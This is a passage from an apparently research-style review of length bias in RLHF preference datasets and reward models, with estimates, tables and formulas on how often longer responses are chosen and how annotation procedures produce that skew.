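A rate near 70% would be higher than any in the previous section, even though the average lengths differ by only 7.5%. This is possible because GPT-4o's answers to the same question probably vary little in length. Under the model, their standard deviation is only about a tenth of the average length, so a 7.5% gap is large relative to that variation.

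This estimate is less certain than a count. Yin and colleagues describe their correlation as global, so it may partly reflect differences between prompts. The estimate also assumes that lengths are normally distributed, which they may not be, and that the rejected responses in the length check are the lowest-scoring ones, as they are in the preference pairs. Still, the averages alone do not show that PiKa's skew is small.

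### Skywork's preference data

Qi and colleagues list the second version of Skywork's Reward-Preference-80K dataset as having 77,000 pairs and class it as synthetic, meaning automated systems supplied the preferences. A search found no confirmed figure for response length across the whole dataset.

Qi and colleagues study how to choose the most useful tenth of such a dataset, and response lengths in that tenth may differ greatly from those in the full set. Their method scores each response with the DPO formula given earlier, which sums a contribution from every token. It then subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and keeps the pairs with the lowest results, including negative ones. If the average token raises the score, longer responses tend to score higher, so the method will favour pairs with a longer rejected response. If the average token lowers the score, it will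 favour pairs with a longer chosen response. The selection can therefore weaken, reverse or strengthen the skew towards longer chosen responses, depending on the model used for scoring.

Qi and colleagues also tried dividing each score by the length of the response. A reward model trained on the tenth of pairs selected this way scored 74.2% on RewardBench, compared with 75.9% for the original method. They suggest that dividing by length may lead the method to select shorter responses. Training on the longest tenth of pairs gave clearly worse results than the original method, so that method does more than pick long responses. Neither test measures which response in a pair is longer.

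### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

RLCD and PiKa differ from the human-labelled datasets in their responses as well as their labels, so comparing them can't show whether AI labels are more skewed towards longer responses than human labels are. That comparison requires AI and human labels for the same pairs.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides enough figures for an indirect comparison. They trained reward models on 30,000 HH pairs and tested them on about 5,000 other pairs from rm-static, a release of HH. The human raters chose the longer reply in 58% of the pairs. The paper reports how often each reward model agreed with the raters, separately for pairs where the chosen reply was longer and where it was shorter.

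Suppose a reward model relabelled the test pairs. It would choose the longer reply whenever it agreed with a rater who had chosen the longer one, and whenever it disagreed with a rater who had chosen the shorter one. The new longer-chosen rate would be

$$p_{\text{AI}} = p\,A_{\text{longer}} + (1-p)(1-A_{\text{shorter}}),$$

where $p$ is the human rate of 58%, and $A_{\text{longer}}$ and $A_{\text{shorter}}$ are the reward model's agreement with raters who chose the longer and the shorter reply.

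An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, agreed with the raters on 80.7% of pairs in the first group and 56.9% in the second. Its labels would have a longer-chosen rate of about 65%. The equivalent model built on Google's Gemma2-9B agreed on 80.9% and 47.6%, so its rate would be about 69%. Both rates are well above the human rate for the same pairs.

Random errors would have lowered the rate at which the longer reply is chosen. A reward model that agreed with raters 70% of the time, regardless of which reply was longer, would bring that rate down from 58% to about 53%. Instead it rose to 65% or 69%, so the models' errors favoured longer replies, and these AI labels exaggerate the skew in the human data the models learned from.

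Zhao and colleagues also trained reward models with a correction for length. By the same calculation, these models would choose the longer reply in about 57% of pairs for Qwen and 54% for Gemma, both below the human rate. An earlier correction method, ODIN, would give about 63% with either model. How strongly AI labels favour longer replies therefore depends heavily on which model supplies them.

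These rates are approximate. The overall accuracies of the two ordinary models fit a human rate closer to 56% than 58%, possibly because some pairs have equal lengths, but using 56% would lower each estimate by less than a percentage point.

Zhao and colleagues also relabelled about 8,000 other HH pairs with their reward models and used the relabelled pairs for DPO. Their plot of the resulting lengths shows a noticeably smaller gap between chosen and rejected replies with their corrected model, as the calculation predicts.

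The results may not hold for longer responses. Zhao and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen reward model's score rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most HH replies are shorter than that, so they are in the range where length affects the score most.

Arena's newer data could allow a more direct test of whether a recent model favours longer answers more than people do. Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini label pairs that the site's visitors had already judged, but I found no figure for how often Gemini chose the longer answer, which is needed for comparison with the human figure.

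### The survey of 14 datasets

Hu and colleagues make the broadest claim about where the skew comes from. Although many of the 14 datasets in their survey were not labelled by people, they conclude that "human preference labeling favors longer responses", and that reward models learn this pattern and pass it on to the models they train.

The entry called AnthropicHH links to a modified release of HH in which GPT-4 answers replace the replies that raters chose. Any length gap in it reflects how much GPT-4 writes compared with the older model that wrote the rejected replies. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's raters preferred longer replies, and it can't be compared with the 3.9-token gap in the original HH.

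Another entry, HC3, contains answers by human experts and by ChatGPT to the same questions. Its creators intended it for studying how the two differ and for detecting machine-written text. A length gap in HC3 is therefore a difference between human and ChatGPT answers.

The survey's appendix is also unreliable in places. Its entry for an Arena release of 55,000 comparisons describes data labelled by a reward model. That description belongs to the next entry, Policy1.4b, which describes a third dataset instead. The links are a better guide than the descriptions to which datasets Hu and colleagues measured.

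Going by the links, people or votes supplied all the labels in only four of the 14 datasets: SHP, WebGPT comparisons, HelpSteer and the Arena release. Another six depend on AI for their labels or chosen responses, or have no preference labels from raters: the modified HH, HC3, the two UltraFeedback entries, Policy1.4b and ElixLatent, which is built around GPT-4. The remaining four either merge several datasets or have no named labeller in the appendix. The 14 can't be treated as independent observations, because the merged collections may include data from the others.

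Human preferences could plausibly still explain the skew indirectly in some of these datasets, as Hu and colleagues could argue, but not in RLCD, where the label comes from the prompt. The reward model that labelled Policy1.4b, for instance, is meant to stand in for human judgement, and language models such as GPT-4 also learn from human feedback. The HH comparison above shows that reward models can even amplify a skew in human labels. The survey has no test that would separate a rater's preference from a difference in how the responses were written.

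In an analysis of ten reward models, all ten gave higher average scores to detailed answers than to concise ones. But at least one of them, Eurus, was trained on UltraFeedback and related datasets, and another was trained on a mixture of human and AI labels. A reward model's higher scores for detailed answers are therefore not always evidence of what human raters prefer.

The survey supports the more limited conclusion that longer chosen responses are common in the public files developers download, whether the labels come from people, votes or AI. Because the pattern also appears in data without human raters, the survey is stronger evidence for several sources of skew than for human labelling as the main one. It can't show how large the skew is in any particular dataset.

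### Figures for AI-labelled and AI-built data

Estimates in the table come from the calculations above. All other figures are published measurements.

| Dataset or part | Labels from | Pairs | Mean length, chosen against rejected | Longer-chosen rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr version | language model | about 61,000 | none found | none found | – |
| UltraFeedback, Argilla's cleaned version | language model | – | none found | none found | – |
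| RLCD, helpfulness part | contrasting prompts | 40,000 | – | 63.1% | October 2023 |
| PiKa, length check | reward model | 5,000 prompts | 5,343 against 4,969 characters | about 68–70% (estimate) | 2025–2026 |
| Skywork Reward-Preference-80K, version 2 | automated systems | 77,000 | none confirmed | none found | – |
| HH rm-static, test pairs | raters | about 5,000 | – | 58% | 2025 |
| The same pairs | ordinary reward models | about 5,000 | – | about 65% and 69% (estimates) | 2025 |
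| The same pairs | length-corrected reward models | about 5,000 | – | about 57% and 54% (estimates) | 2025 |
| Arena pairs | Gemini | – | none found | none found | – |

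## How many labels length alone recovers, compared with trained reward models

Always picking the longer response recovers more than half of the labels in most of the datasets above. Reward models, which read the prompt and both responses, did moderately better on three datasets tested in 2023. The length-only rule's margin over random guessing was 44% to 50% as large as the reward model's. These percentages don't measure how much the reward models relied on length, because two models with the same accuracy can depend on it to very different degrees.

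### The rule beside the reward models

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, an open language model, and stopped when accuracy on held-out pairs ceased to rise. The models picked the chosen response in 61.5% of WebGPT pairs, 70% of Stack Exchange pairs and 80% of RLCD pairs. Guessing gets 50%, so the natural comparison is between the two leads over 50%:

$$s = \frac{p - 0.5}{A - 0.5},$$

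where $p$ is the longer-chosen rate and $A$ is the reward model's accuracy. For WebGPT this gives 5.7/11.5, or about 50%. The table adds two models that Zhao and colleagues trained on HH in 2025.

| Dataset and base model | Length-only rule | Reward model | Rule's lead as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, LLaMA-7B | 55.7% | 61.5% | 50% |
| Stack Exchange, LLaMA-7B | 59.6% | 70% | 48% |
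| RLCD, LLaMA-7B | 63.1% | 80% | 44% |
| HH rm-static, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70.1% | 40% |
| HH rm-static, Gemma2-9B | 58% | 66.4% | 49% |

The 2025 reward models start from stronger language models but recover a similar share of labels. Because they use a different dataset, their results don't show whether a newer model would beat the length rule by a wider margin on WebGPT or RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tried a larger model, LLaMA-2 13B, and found only a marginal improvement.

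The two columns of accuracies for the 2023 models may not describe the same pairs. Singhal and colleagues tested the reward models on held-out sets of 1,600 WebGPT pairs, 10,000 Stack Exchange pairs and apparently 2,600 RLCD pairs, but they don't state which pairs the longer-chosen rates come from. They present those rates as an analysis of the preference data, which suggests the training pairs or the whole dataset. If so, the WebGPT share has a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 62%, mainly because the test set is small, and its difference from the RLCD share could easily be noise.

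The share also rises when the reward model is less accurate, so a high share can reflect a weak model rather than a strong length cue. Singhal and colleagues trained models with DPO on the same three datasets and used the DPO score to rank the held-out pairs. Accuracy was 57% on WebGPT, 62% on Stack Exchange and 78% on RLCD. The length rule's lead over chance is about 80% of the DPO model's on the first two datasets and 47% on RLCD.

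### Models with the same accuracy

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of two accuracies:

$$A = p\,A_{\text{longer}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{shorter}},$$

where, as before, the subscripts mark whether the chosen response is the longer or the shorter one. Take WebGPT, with $p = 0.557$. A model that ignores length might score 61.5% on both kinds of pair. Another model might score 80% when the chosen response is longer and 38.2% when it is shorter. Its overall accuracy is also 61.5%, but it picks the longer response in 72% of pairs, against 51% for the first model. The share in the table is identical for both, so it can't show whether a reward model uses length on those pairs.

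Zhao and colleagues reported the two accuracies separately on HH, as described earlier, and used them to test a correction called FiMi-RM. The method starts with an ordinary reward model. A small second network then learns to predict that model's scores from response length alone. Finally, the reward model trains on the preference pairs again, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the second network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps. Because the second network can learn a curve, the correction also captures a length effect that rises and then levels off, which a straight line would fit badly.

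| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen reply longer | Rejected reply longer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 points |
| Qwen, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 points |
| Gemma, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33.2 points |
| Gemma, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 2.7 points |

The ordinary Gemma model does worse than chance when the rejected reply is longer. After the correction, it does about equally well whether the chosen or the rejected reply is longer, and its overall accuracy changes little. The rule's share of the model's lead also changes little, from 49% to 46% for Gemma and from 40% to 41% for Qwen. The share can therefore stay almost the same even when a model's dependence on length changes greatly.

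Some of the difference may arise because the two kinds of pair are not equally hard. If shorter replies win mostly in close contests or through labelling mistakes, even a model that ignored length would do worse on those pairs. But unequal difficulty can't explain why the correction cut the difference by 16 points for Qwen and 31 for Gemma on the same test pairs. Two corrections that assume a straight-line relation between length and score reduced the difference less. The better of them, ODIN, left differences of 19 and 20 points.

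The corrected reward models were at least as useful for training without the length cue. Zhao and colleagues trained language models on the relabelled pairs with DPO, then had GPT-4 compare them with their common starting model, adjusting for length. With Qwen, the corrected reward model led to a win rate of 62.2% and the ordinary one to 58.6%, while the average answer shrank from 1,089 characters to 757. They leave open whether a perfect reward model would have no correlation with length, since people often want more detail.

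### Accuracy without the prompt

A length-only rule does not use the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models use it. They used OpenAssistant, a human-labeled dataset, to train reward models built on several open language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The chosen response was longer in 59.78% of their test pairs. They then replaced every prompt with a placeholder or a prompt from another pair, so that neither response answered the question.

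Nearly all of the models still picked the chosen response more than 60% of the time, close to their accuracy with the real prompts. They also preferred the same response as before in over 85% of pairs. Most of what these models had learned to use was therefore in the responses alone. Length is an obvious possible cue, and scores rose almost linearly with length in Cai and colleagues' plots. But fluency and detail can also be judged without the prompt, so the result is stronger evidence that the prompt mattered little than that the models relied on length.

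Their next test removes length as a useful cue. They used GPT-4o to rewrite every test pair twice, once to make the chosen response longer and once to make the rejected one longer, aiming to preserve the meaning. Always picking the longer response therefore scores exactly 50%. Most of the ordinary reward models scored no more than 60%, though some of the drop may come from the rewriting, which could blur real differences in quality. In a further test, both responses suited the prompt but only one kept to a stated word limit, and the models were about as accurate as chance at picking that one.

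The most recent results on HH use ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model separates two classes and is 0.5 at chance. Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as reward models in 2026, and all ten scored below 0.74. Adding four inputs raised the best score to 0.84. The inputs were the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. ROC-AUC is not the same as accuracy within pairs, so these figures don't belong in the table above. They also don't show how much length contributed, because the four inputs were added at the same time. Oprea and Bâra describe each input as weak by itself and attribute more influence to the interactions among them.

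### Agreement between raters

People often disagree about which response is better, which limits how many labels any method can recover. This limit is usually higher than the rate at which two raters agree, although researchers often treat that rate as a practical ceiling on accuracy.

Suppose that in a given pair a fraction $q$ of all possible raters would choose the more popular response. The best possible model picks the popular response every time, so it matches a single rater's label with probability $q$. Two raters match each other with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is never larger than $q$ when $q$ is at least one half. Averaging over all pairs gives

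$$a \le A_{\max} \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2},$$

where $a$ is the agreement rate and $A_{\max}$ is the best possible accuracy. The lower bound applies when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper bound when every pair is equally contentious.

If raters agreed on 70% of pairs, for example, the ceiling would lie between 70% and 82%. On WebGPT, the length-only rule would then achieve 18% to 29% of the possible improvement over chance, and the reward model 36% to 58%. Both would look weak by that standard. Applying the bounds properly would require the agreement rate measured on the same pairs, rather than this illustrative 70%.

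This ceiling doesn't apply directly to two of the datasets. The Stack Exchange label pools many votes, so it should be steadier than one person's choice. RLCD has no raters, so its ceiling depends on how reliably one can tell from the text which of two prompts produced it. When labels come from how the pairs were made, length can even predict them better than experts do, as it did in the legal work that Yang and colleagues studied.

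### Whether a trained length-only classifier could do better

A search found no published classifier trained only on the lengths of the two responses. A logistic regression on the length gap, with no intercept, picks the longer response in every pair if its slope is positive, so its accuracy is the same as that of always picking the longer response. Training adds only a probability for each prediction. If a few extreme pairs make the slope negative, as in the five invented pairs earlier, the regression always picks the shorter response and does much worse.

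A decision tree could do better, because it can treat different lengths differently. It might pick the longer response unless that response exceeds 500 words. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the longer response is the chosen one, given both lengths. The best length-only classifier picks the longer response where $\eta$ is above one half and the shorter where it is below, so it improves on the simple rule by

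$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-2\eta)\big].$$

A tree can improve on always picking the longer response only at combinations of lengths where the shorter response usually wins. If the longer response won only 40% of the time in a tenth of the response pairs, a perfect tree would gain two percentage points. It would gain nothing where the effect of length merely levels off for long responses, as it mostly did in the ordinary Qwen model.

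The nearest published test is in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward. The study estimated weights for several response features from the first turn of each conversation, then used them to predict which of two responses from the same model people chose in later turns. The predictions were right in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Length had the largest weight in the later turns, at 1.84, ahead of relevance at 1.12 and coherence at 0.83.

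This predictor used other features besides length, yet it did slightly worse than picking the longer response does on WebGPT. The two datasets aren't directly comparable. Two responses from one model probably differ less in quality than responses from two models, which would make the preferred response harder to predict from any surface feature. The weight on length also grew with the length of the prompt and in conversations about controversial topics. A classifier given the prompt could therefore be more confident about some pairs than others, but it would still pick the longer response in every pair unless the weight turned negative.

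Singhal and colleagues tried length as a replacement for the reward model in PPO training. Their length-only reward was

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when a response has exactly the target length $L$. They set the target to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. OpenAI models acting as simulated annotators then compared the outputs with those of the starting model.

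| Training or selection | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the trained reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the trained reward models on all three datasets. Simulated annotators may favour length, but this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples gave longer outputs than the length-only reward on WebGPT and RLCD but much lower win rates. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the length-only reward's win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. They suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

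### Where reward models are confident

To see what their reward models learned from individual pairs, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, and they averaged these differences for each pair. A large positive average means the model confidently ranks the pair correctly, and a large negative average means it confidently prefers the rejected response. They sorted the pairs into bins by this average and calculated how often the chosen response was longer in each bin.

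Most pairs had averages near zero, so the models did not clearly favor either response in most of the data they had trained on. In the bins with large averages, positive or negative, the models usually favored the longer response, which the rater had rejected in the pairs with negative averages. Between these extremes, the share of pairs in which the rater chose the longer response rose steadily with the average.

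This is better evidence that the models depend on length than the share of the lead is, because it is based on the models' own choices, including their mistakes. It still can't separate length from whatever accompanies it. A model that rewarded examples and explanations would also assign high confidence to many longer responses, and would make the same kind of error when a rater disliked a detailed answer.

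Singhal and colleagues suspected that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicted the preferred response, had an outsized effect on training. To test this, they trained new models on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the total. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Easy pairs may explain much of the correlation on Stack Exchange, but evidently not on the other two datasets.

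The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which has the weakest length skew of the three datasets and the least accurate reward model. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to models relying on length when they don't learn clearer features from the data. That would also explain why the size of a skew poorly predicts how strongly a reward model favours length, though three datasets are too few to establish it.

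### Balancing the training pairs

If the skew teaches reward models to favour length, removing it should stop them. Singhal and colleagues grouped the training pairs by length gap, in bins of ten tokens, and matched each bin with the one that had the opposite gap. For instance, they matched pairs whose chosen response was about 20 tokens longer with pairs whose chosen response was about 20 tokens shorter. They discarded pairs from the larger bin until the two were equal, so that picking the longer response did no better than chance, and then trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs.

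The table gives two measures of the effect, first accuracy on the held-out pairs and then the correlation between length and score among eight newly generated answers to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
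| Extra mismatched pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, the balanced model is about as accurate as guessing and less accurate than the length-only rule. On Stack Exchange and RLCD, the balanced models still beat the rule, so they must have learned something besides length.

A balanced model is likely to lose some accuracy even if it judges quality just as well. Singhal and colleagues describe using the same held-out pairs throughout, and in those pairs the chosen responses presumably still tend to be longer. A model that stops favouring longer responses will therefore get fewer of them right.

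A smaller training set could also lower accuracy. Singhal and colleagues don't report how many pairs the balancing removed, but each remaining pair with a longer chosen response must be matched by a pair with a shorter one. If the chosen response is longer in a fraction $p$ of the original pairs, the balanced set can contain at most a fraction $2(1-p)$ of them, apart from ties. That is 89% for WebGPT, 81% for Stack Exchange and 74% for RLCD.

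If the balanced WebGPT set was near that limit, balancing removed only about 2,000 of 18,000 pairs. Removing so few is unlikely to lower accuracy by 8.9 points, especially as the model trained on the low-confidence half still reached 58.8%. The argument is weaker for Stack Exchange, where the model trained on the low-confidence half was less accurate than the one trained on the balanced set. The right control would be a random subset the same size as the balanced set, which would keep the skew almost unchanged, as a random tenth of the Arena pairs did for Driss and colleagues. Singhal and colleagues report no such control.

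*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights pairs instead of discarding them. One experiment gave less weight to pairs with a longer chosen response and more to pairs with a longer rejected response. Accuracy fell by 41 points to 46.3% on the Easy test set and rose by 30 points to 72.0% on the Hard one. These results suggest that the right answer tends to be the longer one in the Easy set and the shorter one in the Hard set. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 9.4 points.

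The experiment shows that weighting pairs by length alone can substantially reduce performance, even when no pairs are discarded. A smaller effective training set could still have contributed to the drop, because putting heavy weight on some pairs leaves less to learn from the others. The weights were also so strong that they turned a preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones. *Patterning in Practice* presents the experiment as a probe, not a tuned correction. The paper's own method, which adjusts the weights using more than length, lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only 1.5 points.

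The last row of Singhal and colleagues' results suggests that reward models don't need a strong length preference to recover labels accurately. They added 25% more training pairs, in which they labelled a prompt's own rejected response as better than a chosen response to a different prompt. These pairs teach a model that an answer should fit its question. The correlation between reward and length fell by a third to a half, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

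RLCD is the exception, because balancing left its correlation almost unchanged. Length no longer predicted the label in the balanced training data, so the length skew alone can't explain the remaining correlation. The model may have learned to reward detail, and detailed answers tend to be longer among newly generated responses, even if the balanced training pairs don't show it.

A reward model with lower accuracy on held-out pairs wasn't always worse for training. With the balanced Stack Exchange model, PPO shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and simulated annotators preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time. PPO with the balanced RLCD model did worse than standard PPO, with annotators preferring its answers 44% of the time.

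### Scores on newly written answers

A reward model can behave very differently on labelled pairs and on new answers. Park and colleagues found that the DPO score had little or no correlation with length on the HH and TL;DR pairs. On answers that the trained models had written, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score. This is a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68, close to what Singhal and colleagues found for their standard reward models, also on generated answers.

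This helps explain why models trained on HH and TL;DR produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, despite the small length skew. In one HH run that Park and colleagues tracked, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

Reward gains from PPO also depend on length. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. Gains within these ranges accounted for 2% of the increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The Stack Exchange figure may be higher partly because its answers had little room to get longer.

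Whether a reward model's scores rise or fall with length depends on what the labels reward. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation between score and length across 4,000 generated answers for a reward model trained on all of HH. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on only Anthropic's harmlessness data. It reached 68% accuracy, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. PPO with that model didn't lengthen answers. This makes it less likely that chosen replies are longer in the harmlessness data, as they are in the helpfulness data.

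The correlation of 0.31 that Yin and colleagues found for PiKa is well below Singhal and colleagues' figures for ordinary reward models. This gap may not mean that newer reward models are less sensitive to length, because Yin and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts, whereas Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt. PiKa's answers are also about 1,300 tokens long, and the ordinary Qwen model's score rose most steeply with length in the first 100 tokens or so.

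## How annotation and pairing produce the skew

The makers of a preference dataset decide what to ask raters, which responses to pair, how to turn scores into a chosen and a rejected response, and which pairs to keep. Each decision can make chosen responses longer than rejected ones, sometimes even when no rater prefers length.

A step is *documented* if the people who built or processed the dataset describe it. Its effect on length is *measured* if someone has quantified it, and *inferred* if it follows only from reasoning about the procedure. Nearly all the steps below are documented, but few of their effects are measured.

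| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | What makes one response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | OpenAI's WebGPT models | a rater finds it more useful overall |
| HH, helpfulness part | Anthropic's assistant models | a crowdworker picks it as more helpful |
| HH, harmlessness part | Anthropic's assistant models | a crowdworker picks the *other* reply as more harmful |
| Reddit TL;DR | several models and the Reddit authors | a rater finds it the better summary |
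| Stack Exchange | users of the sites | it has more upvotes, with a bonus for acceptance |
| SHP | Reddit users | it has a higher score despite being the later comment |
| Arena | two anonymous chatbots | a visitor votes for it |
| UltraFeedback | four models from a pool of 17 | GPT-4 rates it highest |
| RLCD | one model under two prompts | it came from the "good" prompt |

### The question put to raters

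WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and supported its answers with quoted references. Raters compared pairs of answers on factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and the reward model learned from the usefulness rating (Nakano et al., 2021). Length was not one of the criteria, but the criteria probably favour different lengths. A longer answer can cover more of the question, which makes it more useful, but each extra claim may be wrong or unsupported. This could explain why WebGPT has the lowest longer-chosen rate of the human-labelled datasets, 55.7%. That is an inference, and testing it would require a second set of raters using different criteria.

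Raters could also call two WebGPT answers equally good, and the released file keeps these ties. An analyst who picks a winner for them at random pulls the longer-chosen rate towards 50%:

$$p = (1-t)\,p' + \frac{t}{2},$$

where $t$ is the share of ties and $p'$ is the rate among the other pairs. Singhal and colleagues give 19,600 examples, which is the size of the whole file, so their 55.7% may include ties. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, the rate among the rest would be about 57%.

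*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how HH was collected. Crowdworkers talked to an assistant that offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful and honest reply, and Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Without further guidance, a worker may reasonably consider the reply with more information more helpful, so this open question probably favours longer replies.

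In the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply at each turn. The released data lists the other reply as chosen. Complying with a harmful request usually takes more words than refusing, so this procedure should make many chosen replies shorter. This is also an inference, but it fits the finding that a reward model trained only on this part gave longer answers lower scores.

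In both parts, the selected reply became part of the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so the shared text in later pairs includes replies selected earlier. In the helpfulness part, these tend to be the longer replies, which makes the transcripts longer and is a further reason to measure only the last reply.

Stiennon et al. (2020) tried to limit the influence of length when they built the TL;DR dataset for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They kept only posts whose original summary had 24 to 48 tokens, and they defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. Raters looked for a short text that conveys the essence of the post.

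A length limit restricts how large the gap can be in tokens, but not how often the longer summary wins. In a 35-token summary, three more tokens can add a missing fact, such as someone's age or what they want to know, so a rater who rewards completeness will often prefer the longer summary. This could be why TL;DR has a larger relative gap than HH despite its length limit, though nobody has compared the same summaries with and without the limit.

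Visitors to Arena receive no list of criteria. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer site that doesn't provide one either. The French government runs it to collect preferences in French, and it had more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side, continues the conversation if they like, and votes for the answer they prefer. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

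Termignon and colleagues warn that some visitors may judge answers by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both carefully. They also expect that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win even when the information in both is about equally good. They cite earlier research for these concerns but give no length count, so the effect on their data is inferred. The votes are public, so a length count would show whether a skew like Arena's also appears in French.

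Visitors to compar:IA can react to individual messages and vote on whole conversations. These two kinds of feedback could produce different skews, because a vote covers everything a model wrote over several turns, so a small difference in length in each message adds up.

### Votes and the time to collect them

Nobody asks the users of Stack Exchange to compare two answers. The comparison comes from a formula that Askell and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and the card for the public dataset repeats it:

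$$\text{score} = \operatorname{round}\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An answer with a negative vote total gets −1. The logarithm groups answers with similar numbers of votes:

| Upvotes | 0 | 1 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 11–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without acceptance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An answer with six upvotes and one with nine have the same score, so they don't form a preference pair unless the asker accepted one of them. Acceptance moves an answer up one score level, so an accepted answer with three upvotes ties with an unaccepted one that has ten.

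The formula therefore removes many closely matched pairs. If longer answers tend to be better, the remaining pairs should have a stronger length skew than pairs based on raw vote counts, because they differ more in quality. The formula is documented, but its effect on length is inferred. Pairing the same answers under both rules and comparing the length skew would measure it.

The formula doesn't account for when an answer was posted. An answer posted in the first hour can collect votes for years before a better one appears, and readers tend to see highly voted answers first. This could weaken the skew, because quick answers may be short, or strengthen it, because a detailed early answer can gather so many votes that later answers never catch up.

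SHP, the Reddit dataset, does account for when comments were written. According to its card, a comment counts as preferred over another if it was written later and has the higher score. The stated reason is that a later comment has had less exposure, so its higher score is more likely to reflect what readers thought of it. The dataset leaves out pairs in which the earlier comment has the higher score.

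Under this rule, the chosen comment is always the later one unless both were posted at the same time, so any difference in length between early and late comments becomes a difference between rejected and chosen ones. If votes had nothing to do with length, but the later comment was longer in 60% of pairs because its author spent more time on it, the longer-chosen rate would be 60%. If later comments were usually brief additions to a discussion, the same rule would make chosen comments shorter than rejected ones.

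We don't know how much of SHP's 62.3% comes from the timing rule. The discarded pairs, in which the earlier comment has the higher score, would help to answer this. If the later comment tends to be longer in those pairs too, timing explains part of the skew. If the higher-scoring comment is usually longer in both the kept and discarded pairs, voting is the more likely source.

The link between length and approval on question-and-answer sites is older than language-model training. In *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers* (2008), Adamic and colleagues found that reply length helped predict which answer the asker would select as the best. This association doesn't show that askers chose answers because they were longer. People who know a subject well may both write more and give better answers, in which case an asker who wants the better answer will often choose the longer one.

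### AI ratings

Cui and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback by collecting about 64,000 prompts and having four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

The models also received different instructions. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this procedure in *ActiveUltraFeedback* with 30 newer models and the original prompt templates. For each response, they drew one of three principles at random and gave it to the model as an instruction. One helpfulness instruction asks for content that is engaging and educational as well as accurate, while one truthfulness instruction tells the model to express doubt and allows it to answer "I don't know".

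If all three principles are equally likely, two responses to the same UltraFeedback prompt are written under different principles in two-thirds of cases. If one of them was instructed to be helpful, it will probably be longer, and it may also get a better helpfulness rating. Part of UltraFeedback's skew could therefore come from these instructions. Comparing only responses written under the same principle would test this.

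The rating templates reward information. For helpfulness, GPT-4 judges whether a response is correct and informative, and the highest grades require depth and comprehensive detail. But the template's description of a good response also includes avoiding verbosity and repetition, so GPT-4 was supposed to reward content rather than length.

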